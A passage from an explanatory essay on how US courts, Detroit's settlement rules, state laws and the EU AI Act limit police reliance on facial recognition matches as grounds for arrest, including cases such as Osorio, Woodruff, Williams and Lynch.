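A federal court applied similar reasoning to an AI match in November 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution after being arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. According to a Reuters report relayed by ID Tech, Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied solely on face recognition and failed to verify who he was, although the department's policy treats a match only as a lead.

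Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to dismiss the suit, arguing that the alleged misconduct had not violated any clearly established law. This is the usual test for qualified immunity, which protects US officials from being sued over conduct that no earlier law had plainly forbidden. Meredith refused on 6 November. He held that the constitution does not allow an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, and that Kilmer was not immune at this stage. He also saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he came to suspect Osorio.

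A judge ruling on a request to dismiss has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Meredith therefore decided only that Osorio would have a case if the match was all Kilmer had. Kilmer may still produce other evidence, and officers can usually appeal a refusal of immunity before trial.

Porcha Woodruff's suit in Detroit got further but was dismissed. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the judge found her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The police had a lineup identification as well as a facial recognition match.

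The judges also differed on immunity. Judge Levy thought the officer in Woodruff's case would probably have it. The difference may come from what each plaintiff needed to prove. Courts have long held that an accusation alone doesn't justify an arrest, whoever makes it, so officers should expect that rule to cover software too. The idea that a face search can taint a later lineup is much newer, so officers have had less reason to know it.

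Some officers already accept the rule that Meredith applied. Jason Killinger is suing over his arrest in Reno, Nevada, after another mistaken match. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that, according to his complaint, the officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest "required corroboration and there was none".

### Why Detroit does not count a lineup

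The defence can ask the judge to keep a lineup identification from the jury. US courts consider whether police used an unnecessarily suggestive procedure and, if they did, whether the witness is still reliable. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the Supreme Court limited this check to suggestive circumstances that police had arranged. In Woodruff's case, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. But under the *Arteaga* ruling, an officer who follows every rule for a fair lineup can put the resulting identification before a jury, even if the software found a very close look-alike of the culprit.

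Detroit has stricter rules, which it accepted when it settled with Robert Williams. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) sets them out in full, and the court can enforce them until June 2028. Before police show anyone a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that there is an independent basis, supported by reliable evidence, for believing the suspect committed the crime. A face match alone does not count, and the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls a lineup based only on a face match "a rigged lineup". Police also may not arrest someone, or request an arrest warrant, solely on the basis of a face match and a lineup identification. They need "additional independent reliable evidence".

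Other parts of the directive deal with particular failures in earlier cases:

- A witness must have seen the suspect in person. The contractor who picked out Williams, having watched only the video, would not qualify.
- The witness first has to describe what happened, to show that he or she remembers it.
- Nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition.
- The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect's, and shows them one at a time.
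- The lineup can't include a photograph that came from the face search.
- Police can request a search only for serious violent crimes and the gravest kind of home invasion, which would rule out the shop theft in Williams's case.

Some of these rules will be more effective than others. Using a different photograph of the suspect keeps a witness from seeing the image that the software chose, but the witness still sees the same face. The lineup that included Woodruff used a different photograph from the one the search had found, and the victim still picked her. The ACLU favours showing photographs one at a time because a witness who sees all six together may choose whichever looks most like the culprit. Psychologists disagree about whether this makes witnesses more accurate or only less willing to choose anyone.

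Detroit also requires two examiners and a supervisor to approve a face match before a detective receives a name. Under the directive, their agreement is part of the lead, so it can't count as the corroboration required for an arrest.

The directive doesn't define "independent", but the form that detectives fill in gives some idea of what it covers. The form has boxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint hit, phone records, social-media records and witness statements. Police would often request these only because of the facial recognition match, so the rule can't require evidence to have a separate origin. The rule also bans relying on a lineup, which suggests a concern with shared errors, but the form doesn't make this explicit. A social-media account may show that the suspect was in another city or only supply another picture of the same face, and a witness statement may concern a nickname or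 amount to "yes, that looks like him". Two commanders have to approve each arrest, and the protection depends on whether they notice when the evidence rests only on the same resemblance.

### Three state laws

State legislatures have mostly written weaker rules. Washington's law, in force since 2021, bars police from using a face match as the sole basis for probable cause but lets them combine it with other lawfully obtained evidence. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, requires additional, "independently obtained" evidence. Virginia's law, in force since 2022, bars police from including a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause but lets a defendant use one as evidence of innocence.

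The table applies these rules, and Detroit's, to three kinds of follow-up evidence. A court might well disagree with the table where the rules' wording is open to interpretation.

| | A second analyst agrees with the match | A witness picks the suspect from a lineup | A bank record, requested because of the match, puts the suspect at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | Not enough | Not enough | Enough, if reliable |
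| Washington | Possibly enough | Probably enough | Enough |
| Maryland | Probably not enough | Depends on "independently" | Depends on "independently" |
| Virginia | Not enough | Probably enough | Enough |

Maryland's wording is the most demanding of the three, but it may demand the wrong thing. If "independently obtained" means that police would have found the evidence without the match, neither the bank record nor the lineup qualifies, and police lose the kind of evidence that best exposes a mistake. If it means only that police obtained the evidence in a separate step, both qualify. Neither reading separates strong evidence from weak, because both readings concern how police obtained the evidence rather than the errors it is prone to.

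Virginia's rule keeps the match from the judge, so she can't give it too much weight. But the rule may also keep her from learning why the suspect was in the lineup. If it does, she will naturally give the witness's choice as much weight as one from an ordinary fair lineup.

The other half of Virginia's rule has a better basis, because evidence that contradicts a lead often remains strong when evidence that supports it does not. If a search using a good picture points to someone else, the defendant can use that result, even though police can't use a match against him to get a warrant.

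Kentucky, where Osorio's case arose, has a statute on police use of facial recognition, which the Kentucky League of Cities cites in a model policy. Under that policy, the process "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest or a search warrant. The policy describes the process as automated comparison combined with human analysis, so an analyst's agreement with a match would also need corroboration. According to ID Tech, a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

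### Two people in the EU

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification from such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This provision requires a second look at the same face. If the two reviewers work separately, neither can sway the other, but both can still mistake the same resemblance for a match. Suppose they are as accurate as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers were on the closest look-alikes. If their mistakes were unrelated, their agreement would raise the chance that the lead is right from 20% to 72%. If they always made mistakes on the same pairs, the chance would rise only to 44%, the same as with one reviewer. Trained reviewers should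 do better, but a police force could follow the rule fully without knowing whether its reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Under Article 26(10), police who use such a system to search recorded pictures for a suspect need authorisation from a court or a similar authority, either in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception seems to cover the most common use, identifying an unknown face in a video of a crime.

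The article also bars police from making any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on" the system's output. This would rule out an arrest based on a match alone, but probably not one that also relied on a lineup, at least on a literal reading, since the witness's choice is not the system's output. It is less clear whether two officers agreeing with the match would be enough. They may have exercised real judgement or merely approved what they were shown, and the provision contains no test for telling which.

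Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, postpones the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027.

### The case for "lead only" rules

Police forces generally reply that they already treat a match as a tip. The Detroit department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that under its policy a match could only be "used as a tip to further an investigation" and could not be the basis for naming anyone a suspect.

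Prosecutors have a reasonable argument that if software did no more than an informer does, it deserves no closer examination. Detectives follow up gossip, hunches and anonymous calls every day, and no court expects them to prove that a caller is reliable before they look at a public record. The Maryland court in *Geiger* took much the same view of a face search. US law also lets police keep many informers' identities secret. In *McCray v. Illinois* (1967), the Supreme Court held that officers need not always name an informer whose tip justified an arrest.

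Stricter rules may also prevent some correct arrests. BridgeDetroit reports that police in Detroit now use face recognition less, and that the department attributes the decrease to its August 2024 policy changes. Critics welcomed this as the intended effect, but it could equally mean that some robberies remain unsolved. We can't tell from the number of searches alone which effect is larger.

The critics' first answer is that officers don't follow the label. The ACLU of Maryland wrote to the state police that in most of the known wrongful arrests, officers had received a warning about relying on the match. These are only the cases in which the rule failed, but they are enough to show that a printed warning can't be the whole safeguard.

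Their other, stronger answer is that nobody can test a search they don't know about. The ACLU of Ohio makes this complaint about *State v. Tolbert*, where police got a warrant without telling the judge that they had relied on face recognition. The informer rule is a weak precedent for this secrecy, because it exists largely to protect people from revenge and to encourage others to come forward, and software does not need that protection.

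A defendant can know about a face search and still lose his appeal partly because he hasn't seen all the results, as Willie Lynch did in Florida. Undercover officers in Jacksonville had bought drugs from a man they didn't know and photographed him with a phone. A face search returned several people, including Lynch, and a jury convicted him. He argued that prosecutors should have given him the pictures of the others. US prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence if it could have changed the outcome. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeal court ruled against him, partly because he could not show that the other people, whose pictures he had never seen, looked like the man in the photograph.

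Whether the secrecy matters depends on what kind of evidence came next. Suppose police find a stolen watch with a unique serial number in the suspect's flat. A defence lawyer who knows nothing about the face search can still challenge the finding, and a poor face search would not make the serial number less unique. The weight of a lineup identification, however, depends on how closely the suspect resembles the culprit, and the face search is the reason to expect a close resemblance. Prosecutors who use the identification are therefore also relying on the face search, whether or not they mention it.

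Detroit's rules require more disclosure than most. Police must include a report on the search with any request for a warrant against the person it identified. The report must contain the original picture and any edited version, describe whatever made the picture hard to use, and state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. Police must also give the prosecutor their search forms in every charged case where they used the technology. The ACLU notes that the defence *may* then be able to get those forms from the prosecutor.

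That last number can be useful. Suppose the database holds a second photograph of the suspect, and a search would return it 80% of the time if he were the culprit but 20% of the time if he only resembled the culprit in the first photograph. If the lead initially had a 20% chance of being right and the search missed the second photograph, that chance would fall to about 6%. In Williams's case, the database held his current licence photograph, and neither search engine returned it. A judge who had read that in the warrant application would have had a reason to ask for more evidence.

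The form covers the rest of the investigation less well. It has boxes for a DNA match and a fingerprint hit, but none for DNA that excluded the suspect or a fingerprint that belonged to someone else, which a detective would have to write under "Other".
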